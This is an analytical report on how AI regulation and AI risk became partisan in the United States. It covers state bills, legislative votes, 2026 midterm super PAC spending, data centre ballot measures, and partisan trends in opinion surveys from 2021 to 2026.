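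Trump's motives are just as uncertain. Basu thinks he saw the AI boom as his own and the safety revolt as an attempt to deny him a place in history. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points to the millions he had spent on shares in technology companies. The memo suggests that people around him disliked effective altruists as a type. He may also believe what he says about China. Any of these motives would have produced much the same posts, so the posts aren't evidence for one over another.

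Showing that party conflict made AI more dangerous would require knowing what the government would have done without it. Congress might have passed the 2023 licensing plan, but the plan stalled while Democrats held the White House and the Senate, well before any president called AI risk a hoax. This suggests that something besides party conflict was blocking it.

Reporters also cover conflict more readily than routine work. The renaming of the AI Safety Institute made news, but its staff's continued testing of models for cyber and biological dangers mostly didn't. So a chronology drawn from the news will make the politics look more important to AI risk than it may have been.

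## Votes, bills and campaign money

By September 2026 the leaders of the two parties had taken opposite sides on AI risk. Legislators can take longer to divide along party lines, because they answer to local businesses and constituents as well as to party leaders. And most American AI law comes from the states, where party leaders in Washington have less control.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

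Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state lawmaking on AI between 2019 and 2022, before most voters had used a chatbot. They surveyed state legislators and also followed bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois through hearings and votes, so they could compare what politicians told a pollster with what they did. They looked for four things that can turn a new issue partisan:

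- **The problem a bill is meant to solve.** Both parties worried about "black box" programs that nobody could inspect, but racial bias called up positions the parties already held.
- **The policy tool.** Most legislators accepted a rule that companies must tell people when they use AI on them. Duties to test systems or report data met more resistance.
- **The people who take part.** Academics tended to have influence with both parties, while a contest between business lobbies and civil rights groups looked like any other party fight.
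- **The policy area, or "subsystem", where the bill lands.** Policing, insurance and schools each have their own lobbyists and old quarrels, and a new subject can inherit them.

AI touches so many policy areas that a bill's sponsors can often choose which one to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call the strategic use of this choice "subsystem shopping". One example is Idaho's HB 118 of 2019, which dealt with programs that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the programs could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that they were not. One Republican replied that no such bias existed. A representative of the state's defence lawyers said that the cash bail system was the real injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The bill only narrowly got out of committee.

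The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then stopped talking about bias and argued that nobody could see how much weight a program gave each factor. He agreed to drop the proof requirement and keep public access to the documents, with no exception for trade secrets. His side also shifted the argument from criminal justice to how the state uses software on its citizens, when a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. Some earlier opponents became interested, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

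The bill also had backing from the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies and helped to draft it. The coalition's members lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want the programs regulated.

In Colorado, some Republicans who had loudly opposed a 2021 bill requiring insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination voted a year later to pause purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. The insurance bill, SB 169, passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, SB 113, and even the police chiefs' association wanted a pause. Only two witnesses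 opposed it, both from the security technology industry.

The facial recognition bill was the stricter of the two, so strict rules don't always split the parties. But the bills also differed in their subject, their witnesses and the sector they covered, and four cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, which excludes any that failed because of party conflict.

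Bipartisan agreement on AI regulation can weaken, as it did in Illinois. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required companies that relied solely on AI to pick people for in-person interviews to report their applicants' race and ethnicity. A small bloc of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted a light rule to avoid a stricter one and Democrats accepted it as a first step.

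### What legislators and local officials told researchers

The survey went to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. The table shows some of the differences between the parties.

| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | −6 |
| They would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | −9 |
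| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | −29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% | −33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | −36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% | −12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | +3 |

Republicans and Democrats largely agreed that AI was risky and that states should start regulating it soon. They disagreed about how far government should go, and about police and military uses of AI, areas where they had disagreed before AI. When ranking the groups legislators should listen to, Republicans also placed private companies much higher than Democrats did.

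Only about 2% of the legislators answered. Those who did resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, chamber and length of service, but they may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample was also 65% Republican, compared with 54% of all legislators, and included nobody from California or Texas.

The small sample, about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, also weakens the findings of agreement. By the usual formula for sampling error, the 6-point gap on ethical risks could really be from 22 points in the same direction to 10 in the other. The 33-point gap on policing could be from about 16 to 50, so the survey is better evidence that the parties disagreed about policing than that they agreed about ethical risks.

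Jacobson and colleagues also checked which answers went together, a version of the test that Dase's "compass" lacked. Among the 91 legislators who had answered all twelve questions in the analysis, the largest pattern accounted for 54% of the variation. It set innovation against ethics and regulation, and had little to do with party. A second pattern, accounting for 21%, did follow party. This is some support for the idea that AI had its own dividing line in early 2022, but the group was very small and ChatGPT did not yet exist. None of the questions mentioned extinction or loss of control.

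In a larger survey, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) questioned 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the partisan gap from 32 points to 16. Officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of specific policies. The study couldn't show that ChatGPT caused the change, but it does show that the parties can move closer together during a surge of attention to AI.

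### Votes on catastrophic risk

None of the bills that Jacobson and colleagues followed concerned the loss of control over AI. Later votes did bear on it, and the most lopsided was over who may regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. According to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025), a state that defied the ban would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republicans voted 52–1 for removal, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, and the Democratic side voted 47–0.

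The senators agreed less than the vote suggests. A senator could reject the ban to protect children online or to defend states' rights, without having any view on catastrophic AI risk. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, senators also had little to gain by defending it.

State laws on advanced AI are a better test. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all put safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful models.

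| Vote | Result | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate, first version of SB 53, May 2025 | 37–0 | All 10 in favour |
| California Assembly, final version, September 2025 | 59–7 | 4 of 20 in favour |
| California Senate, final version, September 2025 | 29–8 | Split by party uncertain; Republicans held 10 of 40 seats |
| New York Senate, RAISE Act, June 2025 | 58–1 | 21–0 |
| New York Assembly, RAISE Act, June 2025 | 119–22 | 24–22 |
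| Illinois Senate, SB 315, May 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 of 19 in favour |
| Illinois House, SB 315, May 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 of 40 in favour |

(The Illinois minimums follow from the number of seats. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so even if all of them voted yes, at least 12 of the 52 votes came from Republicans.)

Republican support for the California bill fell as the bill changed. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists every Republican senator among the 37 who voted for an earlier version, which was mainly about protecting whistleblowers and building a public computing cluster. Legislators amended the bill heavily from July onwards, and the final version required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 55 Democrats and four Republicans in the Assembly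 who voted for that version. The other sixteen Republicans voted no or didn't vote, as did five Democrats.

This looks like the pattern in Illinois hiring law, where Republicans supported a light rule and resisted a heavier one. But in 2026 Illinois legislators passed the strictest of the three laws on advanced AI, with more Republican support than California's final text received. It was the first to require independent audits. Capitol News Illinois reported that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said at a committee hearing that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could carry out audits and how auditors should protect trade secrets, which Capitol News Illinois says addressed concerns from Senate Republicans and Anthropic. TechNet, an industry association, still objected.

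Industry support may explain the vote better than the subject of the bill does. AI companies backed the Illinois measure (Governing, 2026), and Jacobson and colleagues had found that Republican legislators gave particular weight to companies. The support also casts doubt on how much the law will change, since companies have less reason to oppose a rule that requires what they already do. To know whether the audits make AI safer, researchers would have to see what auditors find and whether companies act on it.

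Judging by these votes, bills on catastrophic risk divide the parties less than bills on discrimination do. Colorado's insurance bill split legislators along party lines, and no bill on advanced AI has done so as clearly, although California's final vote came close. Bills about children and sexual abuse seem to divide the parties least. Congress's 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, passed the House 409–2, and Jacobson and colleagues list several bills on children's online safety with support from both parties. Discrimination probably divides the parties more than catastrophic risk does because they had fought over racial discrimination for decades before AI existed, while few politicians had a settled position on rogue AI.

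The comparison is rough because the discrimination bills mostly date from 2019 to 2022 and the others from 2025 and 2026. All the votes on advanced AI happened before Trump called AI risk a hoax, so they can't show whether Republicans would support the same bills today.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes California, New York and Illinois as having essentially created a national framework. Democrats control all three state governments, so Republicans there can vote for an AI safety bill without deciding whether it passes. Their votes are therefore weaker evidence of Republican support than a similar law in a Republican-run state would be.

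### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

Companies and wealthy donors spent heavily to influence who would write the next AI laws. They mostly used super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Federal records up to 6 November show $72.3 million of spending by super PACs focused on AI, according to Gage. Of that, groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour safety rules or want to punish the industry's allies spent $44.4 million.

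| Network | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its non-profit arm; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates |

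The networks' own totals are larger. Public First put its spending above $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Part of the difference is probably spending missing from the records Gage used, which count only money spent openly for or against candidates. For example, Leading the Future has a non-profit that can run issue ads without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

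Both large networks, Leading the Future and Public First, have one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First wants both parties to take up AI safety. The donors' other giving is more partisan. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about six times the recorded total for all the AI super PACs.

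Most of the AI money went into primaries, where candidates from the same party compete. HR NEWS reports an analysis by Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, which found that the two largest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The best-known primary was in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. He lost, but the $8 million may not have decided the race, because his rivals had strengths of their own. The victory also cost Leading the Future funding. Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again.

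### Results by party, and the wave

In the general election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of whose money worked better, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Its candidates lost the three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. The most surprising loss was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. The network backed the Republican there, Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". It spent $3.2 million on her according to federal records, and as much as $4.8 million according to press reports.

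Public First's results closely followed party lines. Gage names four Democrats in its network who won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored AI legislation in Colorado. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The same donors gave to candidates of both parties, and a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than the donors' support.

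In one Florida district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who had help from Leading the Future in his primary, beat a Republican backed by Public First. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican who had wanted to slow AI development, lost despite receiving about $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a group that supports the AI industry. Voters who judged these candidates by their donors could easily have misread their views on AI.

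The two groups that set out to punish the industry's allies claimed eleven successes in eleven attempts, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had only ten targets. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each Republican in a competitive race had an 80% chance of losing whatever anyone spent, all nine would have lost 13% of the time (0.8⁹). If the chance was 90%, all nine would have lost 39% of the time. The real chance that all nine would lose was probably higher, because races in a wave tend to move together and groups can choose opponents who already look weak.

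Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), and the wave had several causes unrelated to AI. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump and found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. About four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll wanted their vote to express opposition to the president (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). To isolate the effect of AI money, a researcher would need to compare the swing towards Democrats in otherwise similar districts with and without it. Even then, the groups' choice of races would be a problem because it wasn't random.

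Guardrails Alliance also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and he lost. His loss is harder to attribute to the wave, but many local factors could have decided a single race.

Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. The network can still be effective without winning many close races, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

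### Data centres at the ballot box

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. (Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts 13 states.) In Edgewater, a Florida city in a Republican-leaning county, 77% voted to ban new data centres, as did 82% in Alhambra, in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County. A party split on AI would not produce two such similar results.

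The measures overstate national hostility to data centres, because they reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised. They are also weak evidence of public views on AI risk, since a resident can vote against a data centre because of noise, water or electricity prices while thinking that talk of extinction is nonsense.

The exit polls are similarly hard to interpret. In the NBC News poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, but reports differ on what the issue was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres, while Truthout and Gage say it also covered AI. Either way, the combined 56% doesn't distinguish voters who fear rogue AI from voters angry about electricity bills. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs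 the Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres stood for voters' fears about losing their jobs and paying more for energy. Those are mostly economic grievances, so they are weak evidence that AI has become a culture war issue.

The wording also makes the issue look more decisive than it was, because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. In the AP poll, most voters named either the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue. AI clearly mattered to many voters in 2026, but few voted mainly because of it.

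CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) has the most useful finding on whether AI cuts across parties. Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, which is unsurprising because opponents made up 76% of all voters in the NBC poll and Democrats won the election. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and those who did still voted predominantly for Republicans.

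By November, only seven weeks after the "hoax" posts, most of those Republicans had neither left their party over AI nor adopted the president's view of data centres. They fit neither the forecast of a new divide nor the forecast of absorption. They seem to have disagreed with their party on this but cared more about other issues.

Politicians responded faster than voters. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025 but said in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and won the election. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

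An issue can therefore become associated with one party even while both parties' voters agree about it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports an exit poll published by Climate Power, a climate campaign group, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. The group has an obvious interest in that result. But if politicians believe it, Democrats have a reason to campaign harder on data centres, and Republicans have to decide whether to copy them, as Abbott did, or defend the president.

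## Opinion surveys: party and concern about AI from 2021 to 2026

To tell whether views on AI are coming to line up with party, pollsters need to have asked the same question for years, beginning before politicians took sides. The 2026 exit polls can't show such a trend because they surveyed voters on a single day, at the end of a loud campaign over data centres. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

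### How the parties changed places

The table gives the percentage who said they were more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
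| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Pew ran the 2026 survey in June, three months before Trump's "hoax" posts, so the posts can't have caused the reversal.

As ChatGPT spread in 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap barely changed. After that, concern moved ten points in opposite directions in the two parties, shifting the gap by 20 points. Half of that shift came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, as the presidency passed from Biden to Trump.

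The gap between the parties in 2026 is half the size it was in 2021, and by that measure AI divides Americans less than it did before ChatGPT. The case for politicisation rests on the direction of the change. In 2021 Republicans were the warier party for reasons that had little to do with their leaders, who had barely mentioned AI. By 2026 supporters of each party leaned the way its leaders did.

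The crossing also explains why some careful surveys found no partisan division. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), based on an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public interest. That was a fair description at the time. The parties were one point apart on Pew's question that year, but only because their lines were crossing.

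Pew's figures also allow a rough version of the test with the invented town, where the middle stayed full under sorting and emptied under polarisation. In 2023, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, 36% gave the middle answer and 10% were more excited. In 2026 the figures were 52%, 37% and 9%. This looks like sorting, because national opinion hardly changed while the gap between the parties went from +13 to −7.

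The share who were equally concerned and excited, however, fell from 40% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 31% to 40% among Republicans. The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned rose by only one point, to 10%, so the tech right has not made its party's voters enthusiastic about AI, and at most they have become more ambivalent.

The question is a crude measure, though, because it allows only three answers. Someone who fears a rogue AI and someone who is tired of customer service chatbots both count as more concerned, and the figure doesn't change if the first person goes from uneasy to terrified. The question also doesn't mention catastrophe, so it measures the mood around AI, which politicians can use, and only indirectly what people think about AI risk.

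### The ends moved and the middle didn't

Most of the change was among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats, or among moderate and liberal Republicans.

Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans probably account for most of the change in their parties' concern about AI. If liberals are about half of all Democrats, their 18-point rise accounts for nine points of the party's ten-point rise. If conservatives are about two thirds of Republicans, their 14-point fall accounts for just over nine points of the party's ten-point fall. In 2023 liberal Democrats were no more worried than Democrats in general (45% against 46%), but by 2026 they were clearly more worried.

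We would expect this pattern from Fiorina's account of sorting, since the people who follow politics most closely usually sort first, and they are more common at the ends of the political spectrum. But the same pattern would appear if liberals had drawn their own conclusions from who ran the AI companies and whom those companies supported, without cues from politicians.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) is a much smaller survey that allows a closer look at the timing. Since 18 April 2024, it has asked 11 new people a day how far they agree that "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, pays for the survey himself, at about three dollars a day, and a program collects and publishes the answers.

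Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. It rose for a year until April 2025, give or take a few weeks, then fell by almost a point a year. Republicans' average support passed Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Trump's election, and has stayed higher since.

That date is approximate. Eleven people a day is about 330 a month, with fewer than half of them in either party, so chance could move the crossing by a month or more. Jones also recruits online survey workers through Prolific, paying them 30 cents each, and only about 5% of them were 65 or older. Still, Pew and Jones both put the crossing around the change of president, despite using different questions and samples.

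Jones offers several guesses about the cause. Republicans may have liked AI more as it became big business, or Democrats may have soured on it because of Elon Musk. The guess with the widest implications is that people support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the federal government. If so, the reversal has little to do with AI itself, and another change of power could undo it. Jones intends to keep collecting data until at least June 2027, which would allow a test of this theory. Democrats will have controlled Congress for about five months by then, so their support should have recovered a little if the theory is right.

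Some evidence on trust fits the theory. In a 2025 Pew survey that The Washington Times (2026) describes, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, although Republicans usually trust federal regulators less than Democrats do.

The same article reports the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, which suggests that opinions of AI firms also follow the firms' relations with the president. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X shifted in the same direction. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had just punished, had a gap of one point, but Harris had not ranked it before 2026, so its earlier gap is unknown.

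### Who loses from AI, and which party they vote for

Beliefs about AI's effect on jobs are more concrete than concern about AI in daily life. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%, so the gap reversed, from 12 points higher among Republicans to 7 points higher among Democrats. Almost all of the change was among Democrats, whose share rose by 17 points.

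A larger study examined the beliefs behind those answers before the parties switched positions. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 people in November 2023, half in the United States and half in Canada. Respondents watched a short, neutral video about ChatGPT and read about a company that had adopted such a tool. They then predicted what would happen to eight outcomes, including the company's profits, the price and quality of its products, its workers' wages and skills, and how many people it would employ.

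Borwein and colleagues used latent class analysis to look for groups of people with similar beliefs. Across the whole sample, people who expect lower wages also tend to expect less hiring. The method finds hidden groups that explain such links, so that within each group, a person's answer on wages doesn't help predict her answer on hiring. The researchers choose the number of groups, and they settled on four, partly because each group added after the fourth improved the fit by less.

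| Type | Share | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Firms profit, while workers lose jobs and wages and customers get worse products at higher prices |
| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers become better at their jobs and products improve, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI changes little |

American Substituters were more likely than Complementers to say they had voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to say they had voted for Biden. They were also more likely to support taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers preferred spending on education and retraining. These differences were of degree, since regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular policies across the four types.

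In Canada, by contrast, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the New Democratic Party, which is left-wing and has close ties to trade unions. So the belief that machines will take people's work and give them nothing in return isn't inherently right-wing or left-wing. The party it helps seems to depend on which party has courted the people who hold it.

Borwein and colleagues warn that their American result may be out of date because the Trump administration has allied itself with the big AI firms since 2023. They doubt that the beliefs will go away, and ask how long Republican leaders can promote a technology that so many of their voters regard as a threat. Pew's figures partly support this. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by six points, but the share who expected it to destroy jobs fell by only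 two. Many Republicans seem to have become less worried about AI without becoming more hopeful about its effect on work.

Politicians may redirect the anxiety. Borwein and colleagues point out that when earlier waves of automation eliminated jobs, populists blamed trade and migrants, and no anti-machine party emerged. If Republican leaders do the same with AI, job losses could feed the culture war over immigration while AI itself gets little attention. Neither Dase's forecast nor the simple version of absorption allows for this outcome.

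YouGov drew the study's sample from volunteers, the answers are unweighted, and the analysis excludes about 1,000 respondents with missing answers. The study covers only economic beliefs, not loss of control. A link between a belief in 2023 and a vote in 2020 can't show whether the belief or the vote came first. Magistro said in Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* that attitudes to AI were still "very malleable".

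### Questions that divide the parties, and questions that don't

How divided Americans look depends heavily on the question. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) surveyed 2,509 adults in February 2026 about specific proposals for AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March whether the government had done enough (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI's progress.

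After the "hoax" posts, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Scripps News reported another October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute.

| Answer | Poll (2026) | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
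| Deepfakes in public should carry a label | Maryland, February | 89% | 88% | +1 |
| A treaty should regulate large-scale AI | Maryland, February | 78% | 82% | −4 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 66% | 71% | −5 |
| A new federal agency should oversee AI | Maryland, February | 79% | 85% | −6 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 55% | 68% | −13 |
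| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 24% | 40% | −16 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, October | about half | about three-quarters | more than −20 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March | 53% | 77% | −24 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 36% | 66% | −30 |

The Maryland figures are encouraging for anyone who wants AI policy to stay bipartisan, since at least three quarters of each party want an agency and a treaty. In the summer the same programme surveyed 19,564 people in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In the least enthusiastic of these, 66% of Republicans wanted the agency.

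These numbers probably overstate the support a real bill would get. The programme briefs people on a proposal before asking their opinion, and it recruits from panels of volunteers, of whom fewer than one in ten responded. Respondents also judge the idea without the sponsor, price and opposing advertisements that a real bill would soon have. The Maryland surveys do show, however, that most Republicans don't object to the idea of an AI regulator in itself.

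The question about "too little" regulation is different because it asks respondents to judge the government, which in 2026 was Trump's. A Republican can favour an agency and still be reluctant to say that his own party has failed to act. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore reflect party loyalty more than views on AI. Even so, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

Views on AI regulation were much more partisan when Annenberg's survey question named Trump and Kamala Harris. Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on the regulation itself, but 65 points apart on whether Harris would have handled it better than Trump, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying yes. Annenberg stresses that this was the smallest gap of the eight issues it tested, and that the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

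Among the risks, the parties differ most on inequality, which they disagreed about long before AI. Environmental harm looks similar. In a September AP poll, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In 2022, state legislators also divided most sharply over policing and weapons, which the parties already disputed. By contrast, majorities of both parties in the ABC poll saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, which 73% of all adults feared.

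The party gap on extinction lies between these extremes. If about 700 people from each party answered the question, the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of 11 to 21 points for the true gap. The range would be a little wider if ABC asked only half its sample, as it did for several questions. The gap is therefore real, but it has reversed since May 2023, when a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*.

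The two polls on speed are the hardest to reconcile. YouGov found a five-point gap in early June, and AP-NORC found one of more than 20 points in October. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, while AI executives asked for a slowdown and the president refused. But the firms also use different panels and wording, and one poll from each is not enough to tell how much of the difference is real change.

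### How much people care

People can believe that AI may end humanity and still not prioritize it as an issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Jain says that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI highly, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank it highly. So about 7% of the voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone named it as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with 6% of voters in general. Fear of extinction therefore had almost no bearing on whether a voter treated AI as a priority, though rounding could shift the 7% figure by several points either way.

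Many of those voters may have been expressing a vague dread, may think nobody can do anything about the risk, or might care more if a candidate gave them a choice. Whatever the reason, a 16-point partisan gap on extinction matters less for elections than a 16-point gap on inflation would. That also counts, for now, against the prediction that AI will become the culture war's main front. But the poll predates the events of September, and attention to AI rose sharply after them.

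### The price of slowing down

How dangerous AI is and what to do about it are separate questions, and much of the disagreement over what to do concerns China. Politico and the London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, as Trump's posts were appearing. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks the results down by 2024 vote.

| | All adults | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
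| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue developing it | 31% | 40% | 28% |

The most frightened people were equally common on the left and right. In total, 61% of people on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 11 points. Support for a pause differed by 14 points, so most, but not quite all, of the disagreement over a pause reflected the disagreement over danger. For every 100 people on the right who saw at least a moderate risk, 72 wanted a pause, compared with 81 on the left.

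Competition with China may explain some of that remainder. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. AP-NORC also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to competing with countries such as China. However, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was highly important to keep AI under human control.

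An earlier Fox News poll seems to contradict Politico's. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and only two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But Fox described the benefit of careful development and left voters to infer the drawback, which Politico stated. People generally favor caution less once they are told what they might lose by it, and opponents of AI regulation will make sure to tell them.

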